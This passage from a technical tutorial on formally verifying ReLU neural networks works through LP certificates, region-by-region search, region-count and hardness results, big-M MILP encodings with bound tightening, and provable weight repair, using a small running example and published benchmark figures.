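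Suppose we want the nearest input to the seed (−0.5, 0.1) with y ≥ 0.2. The pre-activations at the seed are s1 = −0.4 and s2 = −0.6, so both units are inactive and y = 0 throughout the region. The LP is therefore infeasible and gives no distance. The gradients of both pre-activations have L1 norm 2, so the region's faces are at distances 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 0.6/2 = 0.3 from the seed. The smaller distance certifies a ball of radius 0.2 around the seed.

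The true distance is 0.3, reached at (−0.2, 0.4), where the first unit has become active and y = 0.2. No smaller change is enough. A change of size r raises the first unit's pre-activation by at most 2r, so raising it from −0.4 to 0.2 requires r to be at least 0.3. The second unit starts lower and would need r = 0.4. For both units to contribute, x1 would have to rise from −0.5 to 0.1, a change of 0.6.

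The table compares the two bounds for this seed and for the earlier one, whose nearest face is at distance 0.25/2 = 0.125.

| Seed | Target | Certified radius | LP in the seed's region | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.25) | y ≥ 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, −0.25) | y ≥ 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | y ≥ 0.2 | 0.2 | infeasible | 0.3 |

In the top row, the violation is closer than the nearest face, so the certificate is exact. In the middle row, the LP has found the true distance, but nothing in the seed's region rules out a closer violation elsewhere.

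Singla and Feizi report that the certificate takes 0.0037 seconds to compute for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, compared with 0.73 to 1.26 seconds for three other methods that compute lower bounds. They took the competing times from the original papers, so the hardware differed, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of about 200.

Its weakness is that the regions of ordinary networks are small. Croce and colleagues counted the test images for which the certificate gives the exact Euclidean distance. With normal training, the share was 0.02% for an MNIST network with one hidden layer, 1.12% for a similar network on German traffic signs, and zero for every convolutional network tested. They then added a training penalty that pushes the region's faces and the decision boundary away from the training images. The share rose to 99.97% for the traffic-sign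 network but only to 0.20% for the MNIST network, and it stayed at or near zero for the convolutional networks.

Where exact distances are available, they can be used to measure an attack's error. Croce and colleagues had exact distances for 12,596 traffic-sign images on one network and compared them with the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was considered the state of the art at the time. The attack's distance was at least 10% too large on 2,330 of these images and 235% too large in the worst case.

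### When one linear program is a full proof

The LP on a single region answers the whole query if the input set lies inside that region. The set lies inside one region exactly when every unit is stable, meaning that it keeps the same state for all inputs in the set. Restricting the LP to that region then excludes no inputs, so the encoding is exact.

Let the inputs of the running example range over [0.5, 1] × [−0.2, 0.2]. At the centre of this box, (0.75, 0), both pre-activations equal 0.75. Elsewhere in the box, x1 differs from its central value by at most 0.25 and x2 by at most 0.2, which changes each pre-activation by at most 0.45, so both stay between 0.3 and 1.2. Both units are therefore active on the whole box, and y = 2x1 there. The largest output is 2, so the LP with the constraint y ≥ 2.5 is infeasible, and this single LP proves the property for every input in the box.

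The same check works for deeper networks, one layer at a time. If all units in the first layer are stable, the second layer's pre-activations are affine on the whole box, and their ranges again follow from the value at the centre and the absolute values of the gradient. These ranges are exact, so the check never misses a stable network. It ends at the first unstable unit, because the formulas for later layers no longer hold on the whole box. If the input set is a general polyhedron instead of a box, finding a unit's range takes two LPs, one for the minimum and one for the maximum.

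If the input set is a box and the property is a single bound on the output, the final check doesn't need an LP solver, because an affine function on a box reaches its maximum at the corner given by the signs of its coefficients. A solver is needed when the input set has other linear constraints, or when a violation requires several inequalities to hold together, as in the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead.

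Stability can also serve as an intermediate step in a longer proof. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that looks for a pattern in one middle layer that guarantees the desired output. The proof must then show that every input in the set produces this pattern, which involves only the network up to that layer. The pattern can be reused for other input sets with the same output requirement. Because the pattern fixes only one layer, proving that it guarantees the output may still involve unstable units and need more than one LP.

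In practice, few useful input sets leave every unit stable, but partial stability still helps because the solver has to consider both states only for unstable units. The training penalty of Croce and colleagues makes more units stable. They ran a mixed-integer solver, which can search over activation patterns, on 1,000 MNIST images with a limit of 120 seconds per image. On the normally trained convolutional network, it ran for almost 2,000 minutes and certified no images. On the networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

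### Solving for weights instead of inputs

When a verifier finds a violation, someone has to repair the network. So far the weights have been constants and the input has been unknown. Repair reverses this and is in general harder than verification. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) asks whether there is a change to at most k parameters that makes a property hold for every input in a set. If the new parameters come from a finite grid, the paper places this problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

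Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce a version of the repair problem to an LP by holding the activation pattern fixed. The output is y = Ax + c, as before, and no term in the formulas for A and c multiplies two parameters of the same layer. If only one layer can change, and x and the masks are constants, y is therefore an affine function of that layer's weights and biases. A requirement such as y ≤ 1.5 at a given input is a linear constraint on them, and an LP solver can look for the smallest change that satisfies it. Changing two layers at once would multiply unknowns by each other, making the problem nonlinear.

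The weights of a hidden layer also determine the pattern. In the running example, changing the first unit's weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) changes its value and also moves its boundary from x1 + x2 = 0 to x1 + 0.5x2 = 0. To keep the pattern fixed during repair, Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network, which they call a decoupled network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are active. The second has the repaired weights and computes the output using the first copy's pattern.

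Suppose the running example has to satisfy the stricter property y ≤ 1.5, which fails at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The repair may change the output weights, which start at v1 = v2 = 1 in y = v1z1 + v2z2. These weights don't affect any ReLU, so this case doesn't need the second copy. Because y is affine on each of the four triangles, it reaches its maximum on each one at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to cover the infinitely many inputs in the square. The output is 2v1 at (1, 1), 2v2 at (1, −1), and 0 at the origin and the other two corners. The smallest total change that satisfies 2v1 ≤ 1.5 and 2v2 ≤ 1.5 sets both weights to 0.75, and the repaired network satisfies the property on the whole square.

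The repair also lowers every other positive output by a quarter. At (0.5, −0.25), where the output needed no repair, y falls from 1 to 0.75. The LP minimises the change in the weights, which doesn't always keep the change in behaviour small.

Repairing a hidden layer can also make the function jump between regions. Suppose the first unit's weights are changed to (1, 0.5) in the second copy only. Its new weighted sum at (−0.5, 0.5) is −0.25. That point is on the old boundary, so the unit outputs about −0.25 on one side and 0 on the other. Because of such jumps, the LP must impose the requirement on a shared corner once for each region.

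Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, using 752 photographs. The original network classified only 18.6% of them correctly. For seven of the ten layers they tried, the LP found a repair that made the network classify all 752 correctly. It proved that no such repair exists for two other layers, and it timed out on the last. The best repair took about eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning by gradient descent also corrected all the photographs, but it lowered accuracy by at least 13.4 points and took over an hour.

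The advantage was less clear on MNIST digits with added fog. The repair covered every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to its foggy version, by imposing constraints at 16,024 corners. Accuracy on other foggy images rose by up to 46 percentage points. One of the two fine-tuning configurations gained 60 percentage points in 1.6 seconds, but it guaranteed nothing about the points between its samples.

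The repair of an ACAS Xu network took 21.2 seconds and was proved only for ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space, because the method for listing regions did not scale beyond two dimensions on networks of this size. On a separate test set, the repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations and broke none of 5,466 correct outputs.

A repair can also cover a polyhedron without listing its corners. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) writes the worst case over the polyhedron as an LP inside the repair problem, then replaces it with its dual, an equivalent LP with one variable per constraint. This removes the products of weight changes and unknown hidden values. For transformers, *WARP* (2026) changes one dense layer before the final classification layer by solving a quadratic program whose constraints correct the faulty inputs and preserve the behaviour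 on others. It uses a first-order approximation of how the weight change affects the output, whereas the linear formula is exact in a decoupled network.

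## Covering an input set one region at a time

Every input belongs to at least one activation region, so a verifier can prove a property on a whole input set by proving it in every region that overlaps the set. If it misses one of these regions, the property could still be violated there.

In the running example, the largest values of y on the four triangles are 2, 2, 2 and 0. These are all below 2.5, so the query is infeasible in every triangle and y ≤ 2.5 holds on the whole square. Two units have only four patterns, so a verifier can try them all. An ACAS Xu network has 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, and nearly all of them match no input. A verifier therefore needs a way to find the regions that matter without trying every pattern.

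### Walking from region to region

Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, start in one region and search outwards:

1. Run the network on some input in the set, the seed, and put its activation pattern in a queue.
2. Take the next pattern from the queue and solve the query's LP on the part of its region that lies in the input set. A solution is a counterexample, and the search can stop.
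3. Flip each unit's entry in turn and test whether the new region contains any input from the set. If it does, and the pattern is new, add it to the queue.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

Step 3 also identifies which inequalities form the region's faces, because flipping a unit whose inequality is redundant normally gives an empty region. Each test needs only the first phase of the simplex method, and keeping a record of tested patterns avoids testing the same one twice.

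Starting from (0.5, −0.25), the walk covers the running example in four visits:

| Triangle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Largest y | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | active | active | 2 | bottom, top |
| bottom | inactive | active | 2 | left |
| top | active | inactive | 2 | none |
| left | inactive | inactive | 0 | none |

The right-hand triangle has a third face, x1 = 1, but that is the edge of the square and has no unit to flip.

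If the input set is convex, the walk reaches every region that meets it. A straight line from the seed to a point of the set in any such region stays inside the set and passes from region to region through shared faces. Each crossing changes the state of one unit, as long as the line avoids the corners where several boundaries meet. Shifting the end point slightly is enough to avoid them. Since the walk queues the region behind every face, it reaches each region on the line in turn.

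Units that share a boundary are an exception, because crossing it changes all of them at once. Suppose the running example had a third unit with the same weights as the first. Flipping the first unit alone would leave only the line x1 + x2 = 0. This flat set contains no new inputs, but the walk must still queue it, because flipping the third unit next reaches the region on the other side. An implementation that discarded flat sets would visit only the right and top triangles, then report the property as proved after covering half the square.

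In a deeper network, flipping an early unit also changes the coefficients of the later inequalities. Xu and colleagues therefore go through the first layer's regions one at a time, then through the pieces that the second layer cuts each region into, and so on for later layers. In one of their examples, the network has two inputs and hidden layers of ten and five units. The first layer cuts the input square into 20 regions, and the second layer raises the total to 41, out of 32,768 possible activation patterns.

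Before each of these walks, they exclude the units that are stable on the current set, since flipping one would leave the set. This lowers the worst case for a layer from 2^M patterns to 2^T, where M is the number of units and T is the number of unstable ones.

Xu and colleagues checked three of the ten ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, using Python and a general-purpose LP solver. For two of the properties, they found a violation in the first region of every violating network. For the third, they identified most of the violating networks after 10,000 regions. Proving that a property holds requires covering every region in the input set.

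Another test used 50 images and an MNIST classifier with 60 hidden units. Changes of at most 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, could flip the label of 11 images. The number of regions within that range varied widely from image to image. With changes of up to 0.05, many images had a violation in the region containing the image, while for others the walk went through more than 10,000 regions before finding one.

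The same walk can find the exact distance to the nearest violation. Each time it finds a violation, it shrinks the input set to a box around the seed whose radius is the distance to that violation, since anything outside the box is farther away. For the seed (−0.5, 0.1) and the target y ≥ 0.2, the seed's own region gave no answer, but the LP in the top triangle finds a violation at distance 0.3. The second unit's boundary is also 0.3 away, so no unvisited region has a closer point, and the walk stops with 0.3 as the exact distance.

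Other properties can be checked from each region's formula alone. In the running example, the coefficient of x1 is 2, 1, 1 and 0 on the four triangles, so y never falls as x1 rises. The coefficient of x2 is positive on one triangle and negative on another, so y is not monotonic in x2.

A verifier can also list the regions without moving between neighbours. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) goes through the units in order and tests whether each can be active, and whether it can be inactive, given the states chosen so far. If both are possible, the search splits into two branches that can run in parallel. This method doesn't miss regions when units share a boundary, and the finished list can be reused to check other properties of the same network. On small synthetic tasks, its results always agreed with those of a standard mixed-integer solver. The time it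 saved depended on the task and the solver, and when there were few regions, listing them may have taken longer than the time it saved.

### Replacing linear programs with distances

Testing every flip with an LP is expensive. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, keep the queue but replace the LPs with the distance formula from the previous section. Their algorithm, FGP, takes a seed and a radius ε and does two things in each region:

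- It computes the distance from the seed to the decision boundary given by the region's affine formula. If this is less than ε, it runs the network on the nearest point of that boundary. If the label there differs, or two classes tie, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise FGP returns "unknown".
- It computes the distance from the seed to each unit's boundary. If this is less than ε, it queues the pattern with that unit flipped.

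If the queue runs out, the label is the same everywhere within ε.

The formula measures the distance to a whole hyperplane, although only part of it may border the region, so the result can be too small but never too large. For unit boundaries, this means that FGP may queue a region outside the ball, or even an empty pattern, which wastes time but leaves no part of the ball uncovered. For decision boundaries, the nearest point may lie outside the region, where the affine formula doesn't apply. Another point of the boundary may still be inside both the region and the ball, but checking this would take a constraint solver.

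In the running example, suppose the seed is (−0.5, 0.1), the target is y ≥ 0.2 and ε = 0.25, with L∞ distances. In the seed's region y is 0, and the two unit boundaries are 0.2 and 0.3 away. Only the first is within ε, so FGP queues only the top triangle. There, y = x1 + x2, so y reaches the target on the line x1 + x2 = 0.2, which is 0.3 from the seed and therefore outside ε. The queue is now empty, so FGP has proved the property for a radius of 0.25, while the single-region certificate proved it only up to 0.2.

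For the seed (0.1, 0.9) and the target y ≥ 1.3, the nearest point on the line x1 + x2 = 1.3 is (0.25, 1.05), which is 0.15 away but outside the square. The nearest violation inside the square is (0.3, 1), at distance 0.2. The property therefore holds for ε = 0.18 and fails for ε = 0.22, but FGP returns "unknown" for both.

FGP can explore the rest of the queue after the first inconclusive boundary to look for a real counterexample. On four MNIST networks, this reduced "unknown" answers from 7–16 per 100 images to 3–5.

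Fromherz and colleagues compared this version with GeoCert, an exact tool that also searches region by region but solves a quadratic program for each distance. The table shows results for 100 images per network, with Euclidean distance, ε = 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Network | FGP: proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Median time | GeoCert: settled | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
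| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 87 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.012 s | 91 | 11 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 44 | 16 | 3 | 37 | 7.4 s | 20 | over 120 s |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 54 | 6 | 3 | 37 | 6.7 s | 27 | over 120 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | 81 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.025 s | 59 | 55 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 86 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.057 s | 50 | over 120 s |

Across all eight networks in the experiment, FGP returned "unknown" for at most 7 images in 100. Timeouts were the bigger problem on some networks, because making each step fast does not reduce the number of regions. The Fashion-MNIST networks are larger but easier, because they were trained with the penalty by Croce and colleagues that pushes region boundaries away from the training images.

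FGP performs less well for L∞ distance. With ε = 0.01, it returned "unknown" for 4 to 8 images in 100. On two networks it found no violations, while another verifier, ERAN, found five on one and three on the other. Fromherz and colleagues point out that the nearest point on a hyperplane is often not unique in L∞ distance, and FGP tries only one. ERAN uses a relaxation first and a constraint solver where that fails. It settled every image, and on one network it was faster than FGP.

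When there are too many regions to search them all, a variant of FGP can still certify a smaller radius. It always explores the nearest boundary in the queue next, so it has already searched everything closer than that boundary and can certify that distance as the radius. After 60 seconds on three large Fashion-MNIST networks, the average certified radius was between 0.083 and 0.134. FastLin, a relaxation-based method, certified between 0.021 and 0.092 but took less than two seconds.

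### Following the objective uphill

A search for a large output can skip most regions. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) describes a local search that maximises the output over the current region with an LP, takes a small step into the next region, and solves a new LP there. To choose new starting points, it solves a relaxation of the whole problem, then fixes the states of randomly chosen units one at a time until no more can be fixed. Each newly fixed state gives a solution in a different region.

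Every point on such a walk is a real input, so a point that violates the property refutes it. But finishing a walk proves nothing about the regions it didn't visit. From (−0.5, 0.1) in the running example, the LP can't improve on y = 0, because the output is zero throughout the left triangle. A search that stopped there would report 0, although the maximum on the square is 2. Even a search that found the maximum wouldn't prove that no other input gives a larger output.

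A later paper with nearly the same title, *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025), compares this LP walk with using a mixed-integer solver to search the whole neighbourhood of the current point. The mixed-integer search takes longer per step, and the LP walk does better on networks with more inputs, layers and units. In still larger networks, even solving one LP per region can take too long. The paper therefore proposes steps along the gradient, which take less computation but may end in a region with a lower output.

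### How many regions there are

N units have 2^N patterns, but few of them occur if the network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, every unit's boundary is a straight line. A new line crosses the n − 1 earlier ones in at most n − 1 points, which divide it into at most n pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. The maximum number of regions therefore rises from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. For n units and d inputs, it is

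C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. As Huchette and colleagues explain, this equals 2^n if there are at least as many inputs as units, and grows roughly like n^d/d! if there are many more units than inputs. For 20 units and two inputs, the limit is 211 regions, compared with 1,048,576 patterns. A trained network of this size in the paper by Xu and colleagues has 91 regions in its input square.

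Depth raises the limit. Let a layer with one input x between 0 and 1 compute

z1 = max(0, 2x) and z2 = max(0, 4x − 2).

The difference z1 − z2 rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0, so it has two linear regions. Feeding it into a second copy of the layer gives four regions, and a third copy gives eight. Ten copies use 20 units and produce 1,024 regions, while a single layer of 20 units with one input can produce at most 21. Huchette and colleagues describe the same construction with four units per layer, which gives 4^L regions after L layers.

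An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. By the formula, each layer can cut every existing region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so the six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10^38 regions. That is far fewer than 2^300 but still too many to visit.

Typical networks have fewer regions than this. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the average number of patterns at random initialisation is bounded by the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. In the paper's experiments, the bound was tight both before and during training, even on memorisation tasks, which should have needed as many patterns as possible.

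For 300 units and five inputs, the bound is 300^5, or 2.4 × 10^12. Visiting that many regions at a millisecond each would take 77 years. The bound also applies to an average over random networks, so a particular trained network may exceed it. It is too loose to be useful for images. With 784 inputs and 1,000 units it is 10^2352, although such a network has only 2^1000 patterns, or about 10^301. Visiting regions one at a time is therefore practical only when the input set is small enough to intersect few of them relative to the total.

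### Satisfiability problems in disguise

No search strategy can be fast on every network unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, because deciding whether a query has a solution is NP-complete. This means that the problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. It is in NP because, given an activation pattern, a "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time by solving one LP to confirm that the pattern's region contains a violation.

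The hardness follows from Katz and colleagues' encoding of 3-SAT in ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, that turns 3-SAT formulas into verification queries. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v units, and two outputs. The benchmark's description doesn't list the weights, but the following choice matches its sizes and output conditions.

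Each input lies between 0 and 1, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". As before, each clause gets one unit, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "q1 or q2 or not q3", "not q3" contributes 1 − q3, so the unit computes

max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − (1 − q3)) = max(0, q3 − q1 − q2).

This is 1 only for q1 = q2 = 0 and q3 = 1, the one assignment that makes the clause false. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units. If the inputs are whole numbers, y1 ≥ 1 means every clause is true.

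The other 2v units rule out fractional inputs. Without them, setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy any formula with three variables per clause, since the three terms in each clause would sum to 1.5. Each variable gets two units, which compute the tent described above. The tent is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The second output, y2, is the sum of the tents, so y2 ≤ 0 forces every input to be 0 or 1.

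The query y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 then has a solution exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. The largest correspond to networks with 100 inputs and 700 hidden units. The benchmark is meant to catch bugs. The right answer to most verification queries isn't known in advance, but here each formula's satisfiability is known when it is generated, so any wrong verdict is easy to spot.

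### Whether few inputs make the problem easy

The number of inputs in this construction grows with the formula, so the construction doesn't settle whether verification is fast for networks with few inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) answer this question with an algorithm and a matching hardness theorem in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

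The algorithm builds a list of regions one layer at a time. If no layer has more than n units and there are d inputs, each layer cuts a region into at most about n^d pieces. Counting the output layer, a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones, so the list has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The algorithm then solves one LP per region for each inequality in the property. The total running time is

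n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

where N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the constraints, and poly(N) is some polynomial in N. For fixed ℓ and d this is polynomial, but the exponent can be large. With five inputs and six hidden layers it is 30, so doubling the width multiplies the bound by about a billion.

A running time of the form f(d) · poly(N) would be much better. The factor f(d) could still be huge, but the number of inputs d would no longer appear in the exponent of the network's size N. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, the hardness theorem rules out such an algorithm for every fixed depth of one or more hidden layers, even for deciding whether any input gives a positive output.

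A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, gives a sharper limit. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with k variables in time 2^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. If it holds, then for networks of fixed depth, the exponent of n in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d, the number of inputs. A better algorithm could still reduce that exponent by a constant factor.

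The proof encodes the search for a clique, a group of nodes in a graph that are all connected to one another. Each node has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one hidden layer and k inputs, one per colour. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The sum of two inputs can therefore identify an edge. If the clique exists, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. Since the network has no more inputs than the clique has nodes, an algorithm that is fast for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques faster than the hypothesis allows.

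The problem also stays hard when the number of inputs is fixed and the depth grows. Under the same hypothesis, the exponent must then grow at least in proportion to ℓ, and with unlimited depth the problem is NP-hard even for a single input. This is plausible because each added layer in the tent construction can double the number of regions along a line. Approximating the maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

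These limits all apply to the hardest networks of a given size. On a particular network, a verifier may be able to rule out many activation patterns at once without visiting their regions, as branch and bound tries to do.

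## Exact encodings that let the solver choose the pattern

Visiting regions one at a time takes a separate LP for each activation pattern. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, can hold all the patterns in a single problem. Each unit whose state we don't know in advance gets one such variable, δ, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if inactive. The solver then chooses the pattern along with the input.

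### One 0/1 variable per unit

The constraints have to impose z = s when δ = 1 and z = 0 when δ = 0. Suppose we know two numbers, l < 0 and u > 0, such that l ≤ s ≤ u for every input in the set. Then four inequalities are enough:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, then z ≤ uδ becomes z ≤ 0, which with z ≥ 0 gives z = 0. Then z ≥ s becomes s ≤ 0, and the last inequality becomes s ≥ l, which already holds. This leaves the inactive half of the disjunction.

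Setting δ = 1 gives the active half of the ReLU. The last inequality becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s gives z = s. Then z ≥ 0 requires s ≥ 0, and z ≤ uδ becomes s ≤ u, which already holds.

In the other direction, the encoding excludes no real behaviour of the unit, because each one satisfies the inequalities for at least one value of δ. (At s = 0 both values work, just as both patterns did.) Gokavarapu proves both directions and gets an exact encoding of the whole network by applying the four inequalities to each unit. This is usually called a big-M encoding, where M is a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Here the constants are u and −l.

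In the running example, both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], and the MILP has nine variables: the seven from the query plus δ1 and δ2. Setting δ1 = 1 and δ2 = 0 gives the constraints of the top triangle, and the other three settings give those of the other three triangles. The largest y the MILP allows is 2, so the query y ≥ 2.5 is infeasible and the property holds.

The proof above depends on valid bounds, because bounds that are too narrow turn the exact encoding into a restriction. If someone entered u = 0.5 for both units, z1 and z2 could not exceed 0.5, so y could not exceed 1. The solver would then report a proof of y ≤ 1.5, which is false at (1, 1).

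Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode max pooling in a similar way, with one 0/1 variable per candidate that must add up to 1 across all candidates. A candidate whose upper bound is below another's lower bound can never be the maximum, so it needs no variable. They use the same constraints for the highest competing score in a classifier, so a ten-class robustness question takes one MILP instead of nine queries, and they leave out any class that provably can't win before solving.

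### Why loose bounds are expensive

Widening valid bounds doesn't change the MILP's solutions, but it can make them harder to find. An MILP solver avoids trying every combination of the δs by first letting each δ take any value in [0, 1], which gives an ordinary LP, and then fixing δs one at a time wherever the LP's answer is too weak.

To see what this LP permits, multiply z ≤ uδ by −l, multiply z ≤ s − l(1 − δ) by u, and add the two. Both multipliers are positive, and δ cancels:

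(u − l)z ≤ u(s − l), or z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

With the true bounds ±2, this is z ≤ s/2 + 1 for each unit. Adding up the two units gives

y ≤ (s1 + s2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The LP reaches 3, for example at the input (1, 0) with both δs at 0.75 and both units outputting 1.5. In the real network, each unit outputs 1 at that input.

If we had known only that the pre-activations lie in [−10, 10], the same steps would give z ≤ s/2 + 5 and y ≤ x1 + 10 ≤ 11. The bounds ±10 are valid, so the MILP still has a maximum of 2, but the LP's bound of 11 is too loose to be of much use.

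The difference persists once the solver starts fixing δs. With the bounds ±2, setting δ1 = 0 lowers the LP's maximum from 3 to 2, which is enough to discard both patterns in which the first unit is inactive. With ±10, setting δ1 = 0 lowers it only from 11 to 6, so the solver has to fix δ2 as well. The extra work is negligible for two units, but for hundreds it can determine whether the solver finishes.

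Even with good bounds on s, the relaxation has avoidable slack when s depends on several inputs, as Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) show in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*. The next section covers tighter relaxations.

### Intervals, then LPs, then small MILPs

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. The fastest method is interval arithmetic. To get the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper bound of its input and each negative weight by the lower bound. If the input set is a box, this bound is exact for the first layer, because the inputs vary independently. In later layers, the method does not account for units depending on the same inputs.

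An LP can take some of that dependence into account by maximising or minimising s subject to all the constraints up to the unit in question, with every δ relaxed to [0, 1]. Keeping the δs at 0 or 1 instead makes the problem a small MILP that gives the true bound, but for a unit in a late layer it can be about as hard as the original query. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop such an MILP early and still use the best upper bound it has proved.

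Suppose the running example continued with a third unit in a second hidden layer, whose pre-activation is s3 = y − 2.5.

| Method | Range of y | Range of s3 | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [−2.5, 1.5] | unstable |
| LPs | [0, 3] | [−2.5, 0.5] | unstable |
| MILPs | [0, 2] | [−2.5, −0.5] | inactive |

Interval bounds give 4 because they allow both units to output 2 at once, which is impossible because s1 + s2 = 2x1 can't exceed 2. Only the MILP shows that the third unit is always inactive.

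For a stable unit, the constraint is z = 0 or z = s. It needs no δ, and refining the unit's bounds wouldn't improve the encoding. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start by computing interval bounds for every unit, then solve LPs only for the units that those bounds don't prove stable. They check the upper bound first, since they don't need a lower bound if the upper one shows that the unit is inactive. They call this progressive bounds tightening. In their experiments, they computed bounds with intervals and LPs, but not MILPs.

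### What tight bounds made possible

Earlier MILP verifiers also used big-M constraints. Tjeng and colleagues traced the speed of their verifier to three design choices. They removed each choice in turn and ran the verifier on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits, allowing each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 1, to change by up to 0.1. The table shows the average time per image.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | LPs in the search | Timed out |
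|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| LPs for all bounds, without intervals first | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images, not just those near the input | 1.5 s | 56 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| The same constant M in place of u and −l | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

(The third version also needed about an hour of preparation, once for the whole test set.)

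Using a single M, the larger of u and −l, can make the relaxation much looser than using separate bounds. For a unit with l = −10 and u = 0.1, the relaxed constraints at s = 0 allow z up to about 0.1 with separate bounds, but up to 5 with a single M of 10. The extra slack carries over into the LPs that bound later layers, which is probably why computing bounds takes so much longer.

With all three choices, the method could handle networks with far more units than any earlier complete verifier could. The next table gives results for six networks. An image counts as refuted if the network misclassifies it, either unchanged or after a permitted change. The time limit was 1,200 seconds per image.

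| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Mean time | Certified | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 92.79% | 4.21% | 3.00% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 97.26% | 2.73% | 0.01% |
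| MNIST, 2 layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 90.26% | 9.74% | 0% |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 500, certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 22.40% | 77.29% | 0.31% |

Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst loss near each training image, while adversarial training minimises the loss on examples from an attack. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one has more than four times as many unstable units and takes almost 40 times as long to verify. The network with 500 ReLUs is the slowest. The total number of units is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, and the number of unstable units is a somewhat better one.

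The residual network is large, but it misclassifies 72.93% of the unperturbed test images, so its certified rate was bound to be low. For the same reason, its fast average time is weak evidence of how the method would perform on an accurate network of that size. All six networks also had some form of robust training, which tends to make units stable.

The solver settled every image for the small convolutional MNIST network with certified training at four radii from 0.1 to 0.4, so the exact error rates show how much an attack can miss. Projected gradient descent, a strong attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient, gave an error rate of 4.11% at a radius of 0.1, close to the true 4.38%. At 0.4 it gave 39.22%, while the true rate was 48.98%.

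Tjeng and colleagues also tried setting small weights to zero. In the network with 500 units, they removed 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%.

### Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time

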